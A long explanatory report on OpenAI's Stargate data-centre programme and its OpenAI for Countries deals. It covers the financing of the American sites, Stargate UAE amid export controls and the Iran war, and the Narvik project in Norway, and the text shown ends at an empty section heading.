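# Stargate UK, OpenAI's Stargate programme and OpenAI for Countries

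## The American Stargate venture and OpenAI's offer to other countries

Stargate UK is a plan by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, seven months after the three companies announced it.

Stargate UK takes its name from a much larger American project. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first used "Stargate" in January 2025 for a venture to build data centres across the United States. That May it began to offer other governments something similar through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Britain's deal is part of that programme.

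### Chips, power and tenants

Companies train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and mostly come from Nvidia. The industry calls the capacity they provide compute. Because chips differ so much from one generation to the next, companies usually state a data centre's size as the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) compares the demand of a one-gigawatt site to that of nearly a million homes, and notes that until recently the biggest cloud companies' facilities drew a few hundred megawatts at most. Power is a rough measure, because a site announced at one gigawatt may have only land and an application for a grid connection, with no chips installed.

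AI companies often own no part of the data centres that run their models. A developer constructs the building, someone buys the chips, and the AI company signs a contract to rent the capacity for years. The industry calls this commitment offtake and the tenant an offtaker. Lenders care a great deal about the commitment because the rent repays the loan. Some of the landlords are neoclouds, companies such as Nscale or the American firm CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs.

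Politicians tend to call the site sovereign compute when it is in a country that wants its own AI capacity. At a minimum, the phrase means compute located in the country and subject to its laws. People disagree about how much national ownership or control it also implies.

### Who builds, owns and rents the American sites

OpenAI launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025, beside President Trump. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* describes it as a joint venture of four companies, which aim to invest up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's partners are SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor; Oracle, an American software and cloud company; and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is mainly the venture's customer, and its policy paper from the summer of 2025, *Ideas to Power Democratic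 AI*, describes the money as an investment in "new AI infrastructure for OpenAI".

The first campus is at Abilene in West Texas. When Goldman visited in September 2025, the 800-acre complex was half-finished, with 6,400 construction workers and tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs already running on Oracle's cloud service. That day the companies announced a 600-megawatt expansion nearby and five more sites. Oracle would develop three of them, in Texas, New Mexico and an undisclosed part of the Midwest, on top of a July 2025 deal for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years. SoftBank would develop the other two, at Lordstown in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. With Abilene, these plans came to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. The partners also promised to reach 10 gigawatts and the full $500 billion by the end of 2025. Since Abilene itself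 was still half-finished, this can only have meant signed plans.

At two of the sites, OpenAI depends on other companies for chips, construction or power. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage Data Centers is building a campus named Stargate Frontier for OpenAI, and a separate company, VoltaGrid, will supply the electricity. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way...*, an article in the Cleanview newsletter, that VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines in November 2026. Its earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The timing was fortunate because the next governor of Texas has said she would pause all data centre permits until the state has new guardrails.

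The companies that lease capacity to OpenAI bear most of the upfront cost, and OpenAI pays as it uses the capacity. Oracle expects a net cash outlay of about $70 billion on capital projects in its 2027 financial year and plans to raise some $40 billion from lenders and shareholders, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Goldman and other reporters at Abilene that chips are a huge part of the capital cost and that OpenAI could not easily buy them up front, because its revenue arrives over the months in which customers use them. At the time, he planned to rely on a day-old letter of intent from Nvidia to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's infrastructure. By early 2026, Nvidia had replaced that plan with a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

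The sites also burden the places that host them. Goldman lists billions in tax abatements, gas-fired power that may worsen local air quality, and strain on grids and water supplies. The New Mexico project is supposed to bring 2,500 construction jobs over three years but only 800 permanent ones. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites require, so that household bills do not rise, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) found many details unclear.

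### What is running, and what OpenAI plans to spend

Abilene is the part of Stargate that is demonstrably operating. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the campus was running at scale and training its frontier models, according to 秦 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*. The New Mexico site was still under construction in September. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 it will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison. Work at Stargate Frontier was well advanced in October. 鲍 and 张 write that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle have grown to 6 gigawatts, but that most of this capacity is still in development.

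Meanwhile OpenAI has sought compute through other arrangements. On 22 July it announced Project Camellia, a data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, that it is designing and developing itself. The utility Georgia Power is to supply 3.2 gigawatts in stages between 2028 and 2032. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). It also has contracts with cloud providers, including $138 billion over eight years with Amazon and $250 billion with Microsoft. 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) connects OpenAI's move towards building its own sites with poor progress on Stargate. On this evidence, the joint venture of January 2025 is now one of several sources of compute, and "Stargate" has become more a brand for OpenAI's large sites than the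 name of one company's programme.

OpenAI's spending plan changed considerably during 2026. In February the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and presented this as moderation. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase to $750 billion. A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gave a figure of $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that the February figure described compute and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so the different definitions may explain part of the 43% gap. The $750 billion figure is safer to quote because it recurs in reports from July, September and December.

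Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of its cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the building, because their spending does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow. The forecast assumes that revenue will rise nearly tenfold, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

That assumption looks weaker than it did in the summer. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November. This was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, as 박 (2026) notes in *오픈AI, 11월 기준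 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. That would last a little over two years if the company used cash at the rate of its operating loss. But it needs outside money to carry out a plan of this size, and that money has become harder to raise. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

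A stock market listing would be the other large source of capital. OpenAI said in June that it had filed for one confidentially, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes the reason given, which was work on safety and alignment and on how industry and governments can cooperate. Kitson now puts the listing in the first half of 2027 and blames the delay on pressure from the record flotation of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. That can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. The weak funding round may still affect the new date.

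This matters outside America because a developer who builds for OpenAI in Britain or Norway depends on OpenAI being able and willing to pay rent for many years. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which Kitson says makes affordable loans hard to secure.

### The five parts of OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI introduced OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an initiative within Stargate (OpenAI, 2025). According to The Decoder, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, traced it to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where several governments had expressed interest in having their own Stargate. The announcement has five parts, which differ a lot in who provides what to whom.

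OpenAI would first help a country build data centres on its own territory. The stated benefits are the "sovereignty of a country's data", new local industries, and the chance to adapt AI to national data privately and lawfully. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would own the data centres. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and the participating governments would both provide funding, but not how much each would contribute.

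Citizens would also get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services. This requires no construction, so OpenAI can deliver it far more cheaply and quickly than a data centre. In February 2026 the company added a document on the principles behind such localisation.

In the security part of the offer, OpenAI promised to keep investing in controls on its models, including the physical security of data centres. OpenAI has a larger interest in this than a partner country does, because running a model abroad usually requires placing its weights there. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. On 17 May, ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a separate document on its approach to security in the programme.

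OpenAI also proposes a national start-up fund, which would combine local capital with its own. The announcement includes no amounts and no rule for dividing returns.

Under the remaining part of the offer, partner countries "also would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project", and thereby, in OpenAI's words, in continued American leadership in AI. A government that wants a data centre at home may therefore also end up paying for data centres in Texas. The United Arab Emirates accepted a deal of this kind, which included investment in American sites.

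OpenAI says it will coordinate all of this with the US government, and that close partnership with the government is the best way to advance what it calls democratic AI. It aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase. On 12 September 2025 it published a document on the principles that guide the programme.

### From data centres to adoption

A year and a half later it is hard to say how close OpenAI is to ten projects, because the company never defined what counts as one. Of five partner countries examined here, three have deals that include a data centre: the UAE, Norway and the United Kingdom. OpenAI has paused the British project and never signed a contract for the Norwegian capacity, at Narvik. The deals with the other two, Malta and Chile, both date from 2026 and concern the use of OpenAI's products. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and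 back startups* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Malta agreed in May to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. Abu Dhabi, which already had a data centre project, signed four further deals with OpenAI in November, covering permits and investments. OpenAI still wants to build abroad, and George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads the programme, has courted Canada for data centres.

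A deal about adoption can commit the parties to very little, as Chile's does. Ximena Lincolao, the science minister, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 November 2026 on the sidelines of a conference in California. Such a memorandum states shared intentions and usually has no legal force. Constantin describes this one as non-binding, and OpenAI wrote that it "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and train civil servants to use it safely. Start-ups may receive technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan, and the parties will decide later what each provides.

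The deal with Chile leaves out nearly everything expensive in OpenAI's May 2025 offer. Chile gets no data centre, puts no money into Stargate, and receives mentoring instead of a start-up fund. The minister said that no other Latin American country had such a direct collaboration, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). The risk to Chile is small, and the country already has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries. OpenAI likely gains a foothold, because officials who train on its tools may well want to buy them later.

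OpenAI says that the US government supports this partnership too, through the American SI Exports Program, a Department of Commerce scheme that helps American AI companies win business abroad. OpenAI is an "anchor partner" in the scheme. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The administration has separately pushed for federal financing of AI exports. In May 2025 an OpenAI announcement had only mentioned "coordination with the US government", but by November 2026 a government office was promoting even an agreement that involved no money.

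### What "sovereign" can mean

People who argue about sovereign compute often mean different things by it, and at least five come up.

Location is the simplest, and means that the machines are in the country. Data then travels a shorter distance, and local inspectors and, in an emergency, the local government can reach the site.

A data centre in Britain is subject to British law, but an American company that handles data there is still subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are abroad.

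The building and the chips may belong to different companies, as they do at the American sites. A national firm can own both and still depend on a single foreign tenant for its income.

The operator runs the machines day to day. It holds the passwords, installs updates and can cut off a customer. At Abilene the operator is Oracle's cloud business, although the campus exists to serve OpenAI.

Control of the model is separate from all of these. A state could own the land, the building, the power plant and every chip, and OpenAI would still decide which version of a model runs, what it refuses to do, what it costs and when it is withdrawn. To make those decisions itself, a government would have to train its own model or use an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download.

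OpenAI's announcement promises to support the sovereignty of a country's *data*. This mainly concerns where the data is held and, to a lesser degree, which country's laws apply to it. A local data centre can fairly be said to provide this, but many people take "sovereignty" to mean much more.

OpenAI's positive case rests on "democratic AI", which its announcement defines as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples are people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, safeguards against governments using it to amass control, and free competition. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* contrasts this with China, which it says wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 with an autocratic version of the technology. It says America and Europe built the world's financial "rails" together and urges them to do the same with AI. The argument is that if countries are going to build on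 someone else's system, an American one is safer for their freedoms than a Chinese one.

Critics object to the terms of the partnership. The Decoder pointed out that it envisions cooperation under American leadership and does not push for European independence, and that OpenAI's companion proposals for Europe contain a long list of demands on governments and few concrete commitments by the company. It concluded that Europe is expected to invest without having a say in decisions. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, a May 2026 essay by the British campaign group Privacy International, does not discuss OpenAI for Countries by name, but its concern that governments are bringing private AI models into public services without knowing how those systems store and process citizens' data also applies to the programme. The essay also warns that the EU may come to rely on American AI.

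OpenAI says openly that the programme serves American leadership, and the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what the alternative is. If a country's only other choice is a Chinese supplier, OpenAI's comparison is the relevant one. If the country could also build up domestic firms, or run open-weight models on its own machines, the comparison leaves out the options that would reduce dependence, and the word "democratic" does little to settle the matter. The word has to refer to the supplier and the safeguards in its products, since one of the partner governments, the UAE, is not a democracy. Even if those safeguards are real, a government may still be exposed to the supplier's business decisions. Britain and Norway both had some experience of that when OpenAI reconsidered what it wanted to rent, although there was no dispute over data or values.

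## Stargate UAE: a one-gigawatt project backed by two governments

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, its first Stargate outside America, on 22 May 2025, two weeks after it launched OpenAI for Countries. The project is a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts its cost at $30 billion. The cluster is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled a week before OpenAI's announcement and which is supposed to reach five gigawatts. At that size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

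### Who builds, owns and runs the site

The developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. A contract with G42 is therefore close to a contract with the state. G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is building the project, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

A joint press release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank, 2025), describes the other partners' roles. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the networking and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the release doesn't mention a specific task for it.

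At the launch, the companies did not disclose how they would split the cost, how much capacity OpenAI had to rent, or for how long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips, and estimates the capital cost at $37.9 billion, somewhat above the Reuters figure. If G42 owns the chips, the Emirati side is paying most of the upfront cost, much as Oracle does in New Mexico.

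Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that the project "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty". The UAE hosts the project and probably owns it, but American companies run the machines and OpenAI controls the models. The terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) also reserve the compute on the wider campus for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

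### What each government gave

The UAE needed a deal with Washington because it could not buy the best chips without one. In late 2023 the Biden administration expanded its export controls and effectively stopped Nvidia's flagship chips from reaching the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close technology ties with Chinese firms, and American officials feared that the chips would end up in China. According to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*, Gulf governments then had to halt or delay large projects, and Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

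In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It included a preliminary US agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Middle East Eye gave the figure as 500,000.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, Reuters reported. It also promised strict measures to prevent diversion, in which chips, or access to them, pass to someone Washington has not approved. The two governments would work together on know-your-customer checks to identify whoever rents the compute.

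The promise about China is narrow. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* found that Emirati officials claimed to be "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and one by the UAE in American Stargate infrastructure, but gives no amount for the second. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, had been a partner in the American venture since January, so some of the Emirati money may have been planned before the May deal. OpenAI also said the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

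### From licences to a list of approved companies

Even with the framework in place, exporters needed licences from the Commerce Department before they could ship anything, and for six months these were slow to come. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in the summer of 2025 that the department did not plan to approve any chips for G42 itself. G42 tried to reassure officials about security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the company's data centres have monitoring that can detect unusual levels of computing, a possible sign that a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

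The department approved a first batch in November 2025. G42 could buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Two months later, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute urged the department to publicise those requirements. One known requirement was that the chips run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework that the department had approved, according to The Standard's *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost*. By April 2026 the State Department was calling this system "already operational", as Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported.

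On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the main parties. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows advanced AI chips to go without a licence to UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the approved list. MGX is not on the list, but the department intends to review its applications favourably.

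The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries that have easier access to military and dual-use goods. NATO members and other allies make up most of the group, and Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes. The department's stated reasons include the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no expiry date. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, with American investors owning most of it (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). Because G42 is a national champion, that change would further complicate any claim that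 the compute is sovereign.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The partners promised 200 megawatts in 2026. As of early December there is no public confirmation that this capacity is running.

Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and by November two buildings were partly up. In December, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. The third quarter seems to have passed without an opening, since in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as "expected".

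Epoch AI counted no capacity as running when it updated its entry on 18 November, and projected 200 megawatts for December. This is not strong evidence either way, because its latest satellite image is a year old and it based the December date partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. That data centre is more than a year late.

OpenAI already runs models on GPUs inside the UAE. Abu Dhabi's government uses the models through what OpenAI calls its local inference service (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). But the GPUs may be in other data centres, so the service doesn't show that Stargate UAE has opened.

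No one seems to have published a count of the chips that have arrived, either. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to hold chips with the computing power of 253,000 H100s. A GB300 has roughly the power of two and a half H100s, so the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its November 2025 licence would supply about a third of that. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it.

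The remaining 800 megawatts are further off. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, earlier than G42's own, even though construction had not clearly started on any further buildings in the last image.

### The Iran war and the redesign

The war that began in February 2026 made the location a problem. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

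In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. According to four of them, the five-gigawatt project will probably be a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus of ten square miles. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign includes missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and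 cooling. Stargate UAE itself is expected to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, or how it would affect costs and timing.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". Neither reply contradicts the report. Spreading the project across several sites would harm it less than it would harm a campus for training frontier models, where it helps to have huge numbers of chips close together. The partners advertised Stargate UAE mainly for inference (running finished models for users), which is easier to spread across sites.

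State-backed companies kept building the campus during the war, after taking measures to protect workers at its height, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The later phases are more doubtful because they need new money. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to invest in the region while the war lasts, and think data centres abroad may look more attractive to Emirati investors. MGX recently increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral.

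### The November 2026 agreements

OpenAI has also found other business in Abu Dhabi. On 2 November 2026 Altman met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who watched the signing of four agreements.

The first is for what the emirate calls Machine-Readable Government. Officials convert policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, and OpenAI's models help check permit and certificate applications against these rules. A pilot is already running for food imports. Stanciuc reports that each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it and that officials make the final decision.

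Under the second agreement, Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors, will work with the G42 subsidiary Inception42 to find investments and assess risks using OpenAI's models. Inception42 also signed its own five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring the models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE and to build products for large organisations. The remaining agreement covers energy.

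Emirati money may also go into OpenAI. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If Abu Dhabi's funds take part, the emirate will be a shareholder in OpenAI as well as its landlord and customer.

### The risk that China gets the compute

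Remote access is harder to police than smuggling because a Chinese company can rent chips in Abu Dhabi and use them without moving anything across a border. Leber and colleagues point out that the American limits on such access were conditions of the export licences, so they ended for the approved companies in July 2026. They also think model weights may become harder to protect from theft, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. In their view, the UAE made no new security commitments in exchange.

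The Commerce Department has since closed part of this gap. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The July rule kept end-use restrictions in force even for approved companies, so the new requirement probably applies to G42. It does not restore the other security conditions in the old licences.

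American officials defend the deal. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, called it "hugely beneficial for the United States" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). The Commerce Department points to its export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against illicit procurement. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told The Next Web that, to the best of his knowledge, the ties with China had been severed after thorough due diligence. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, which is among the main beneficiaries of the July rule, has called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" and argues that the rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

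These assurances are hard to check from outside, so their value depends largely on whether Washington can still punish a breach. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that without "sustained U.S. leverage" such partnerships could end up American only in a technical sense. Washington gave up much of that leverage with the July rule, although the April 2027 deadline preserves some of it over G42.

Some critics suspect Washington had other motives for being generous. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A report by Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after Emirati investments in the company, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the implication, saying the United States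 wants to export AI chips anyway. The Next Web notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

### "Democratic AI" with an unelected government

OpenAI presented the UAE deal as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values" and as a step towards a "democratically powered AI network". The UAE's rulers are hereditary monarchs. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf monarchies could turn advanced AI to surveillance, repression or military use.

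OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has defended the programme by saying that it lets countries determine their own future in AI. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he told a conference in May 2025, according to Schwartz. That is a reasonable answer to worries about American control, but it adds to worries about repression because it leaves Abu Dhabi's unelected rulers in control.

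OpenAI's better defence is its comparison with Chinese suppliers, who moved in with few conditions when Washington blocked Nvidia's chips. But the conditions Washington has attached mostly concern who may hold or rent the chips. They leave the Emirati authorities largely free, within OpenAI's usage rules, to decide how to use the models on their own population.

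## Stargate Norway: the Narvik capacity that Microsoft took

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, its first data centre project in Europe, on 31 July 2025, ten weeks after Stargate UAE. The companies Nscale and Aker would build it near Narvik, a port inside the Arctic Circle, and OpenAI hoped to rent part of it. Construction is under way, but OpenAI never signed a contract with the builders. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent the capacity OpenAI had wanted.

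### Nscale and Aker

Nscale, a London neocloud, began inside Arkon Energy, an Australian bitcoin mining company, and has used its current name only since May 2024, according to Rijo (2026) in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*. Several cryptocurrency mining companies have moved into AI because both businesses need cheap electricity and large grid connections.

GMT8 Press' *Nscale Rises Rapidly to Prominence in AI Infrastructure* reported that Nscale disclosed its first large funding round, of $155 million, in December 2024. Nine months later it raised $1.1 billion from Aker, Nvidia, Nokia, the investment firm Point72 and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In March 2026 it raised a further $2 billion and appointed Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, to its board. Nvidia is both a shareholder in Nscale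 and its main supplier, so some of Nvidia's investment presumably returns to it as payment for chips.

Nscale has built far less than it has sold. Its site at Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, has 30 megawatts of capacity and uses modular units, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. These prefabricated data centres can be delivered in months, whereas a fixed building takes two to three years. The Narvik site would be nearly eight times as large. At the end of August 2026, about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs in Nscale's customer contracts were active, EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reported. Work at Glomfjord for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was six months late, partly because of leaks in the cooling system. The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut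 Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called the company "puny" beside other neoclouds.

Aker, founded in 1841, is a listed Norwegian investment company with holdings in energy, industrial software and seafood. Its chairman, Kjell Inge Røkke, controls it. In September 2025 Aker put cash and the Narvik site, together worth $285 million, into Nscale in return for a 9.3% stake.

### The July 2025 plan

The site is at Kvandal, just outside Narvik. The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, hoped to add another 290, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale (2025) attributed the low price of electricity there to plentiful hydropower, little local demand and limited transmission capacity. Because surplus power can't easily reach buyers further south, it sells cheaply to anyone who builds nearby. The cool climate also reduces the electricity needed for cooling.

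Nscale would design and build the data centre. A 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker would own it, and OpenAI would own no part of it.

The partners committed money only to a first phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the advertised size, and reports disagree about the amount. GMT8 Press wrote that Nscale had pledged $1 billion. Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive 'Stargate' datacentre in Norway* reported about $500 million from each partner, including $250 million in equity. But in their joint statement with OpenAI, Nscale and Aker said they had together committed about $1 billion, of which a little over $250 million was equity "on a 100% basis", meaning for the whole venture. They were to split the equity equally, so each would put in roughly $125 million. Nscale's lawyers, Winston & Strawn, also described a $1 billion project in *Nscale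 Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025). The partners did not say where the other $750 million would come from, but it was presumably debt.

That is $50 million per megawatt. At the same rate, the full 230 megawatts would cost $11.5 billion. The partners said the site could grow tenfold "as customer contracts are secured".

### What OpenAI, and Norway, agreed to

OpenAI was supposed to be the first of those customers. It wrote in *Introducing Stargate Norway* that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to take more later. This expressed interest in renting but committed OpenAI to nothing, and the company named no quantity, price or duration. Even so, Bloomberg soon described OpenAI as the project's anchor customer, and Global Construction Review wrote that it would be "securing a portion of the computing power". Altman's remarks encouraged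 this reading. He said he had always wanted to bring Stargate to Europe if the conditions were right, "and we think we've found that in Narvik".

The Norwegian government was not a party to the project. OpenAI said only that it would talk to officials about possible collaboration, including on the use of AI and Norway's goals for sovereign AI. This is a weak basis for an OpenAI for Countries project, and the state was far less involved than in Abu Dhabi.

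Norwegian and European users did get some promises, mostly from the builders. Aker and Nscale would give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access. Surplus capacity would go to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and the rest of northern Europe. The partners also promised to work with local universities and to offer waste heat to nearby businesses. None of them said how much computing time priority users would get or what they would pay, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the promise of priority access.

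### Microsoft signs first

Within seven weeks, on 17 September 2025, Microsoft signed what Aker (2025) called a "binding five-year customer agreement" worth about $6.2 billion, with deliveries in stages from 2026. Nscale (2025) later announced that the contract covers about 52,000 GB300 GPUs. This works out at roughly $24,000 per chip per year. The contract accounted for just over half of the 100,000 GPUs that the partners had announced for Stargate Norway.

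Aker told its shareholders that cash from the Microsoft agreement would help fund construction, which OpenAI's statement of interest could not do. When the joint venture deal formally closed that October, Aker described the venture as "anchored" by Microsoft's agreement, "alongside" the Stargate project with OpenAI.

In March 2026 Nscale and Aker agreed to fold the joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, as ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported. The site therefore belongs to Nscale, a British company, and Aker, which is Norwegian, now holds its interest in Narvik through its Nscale shares.

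### April 2026: three accounts of one deal

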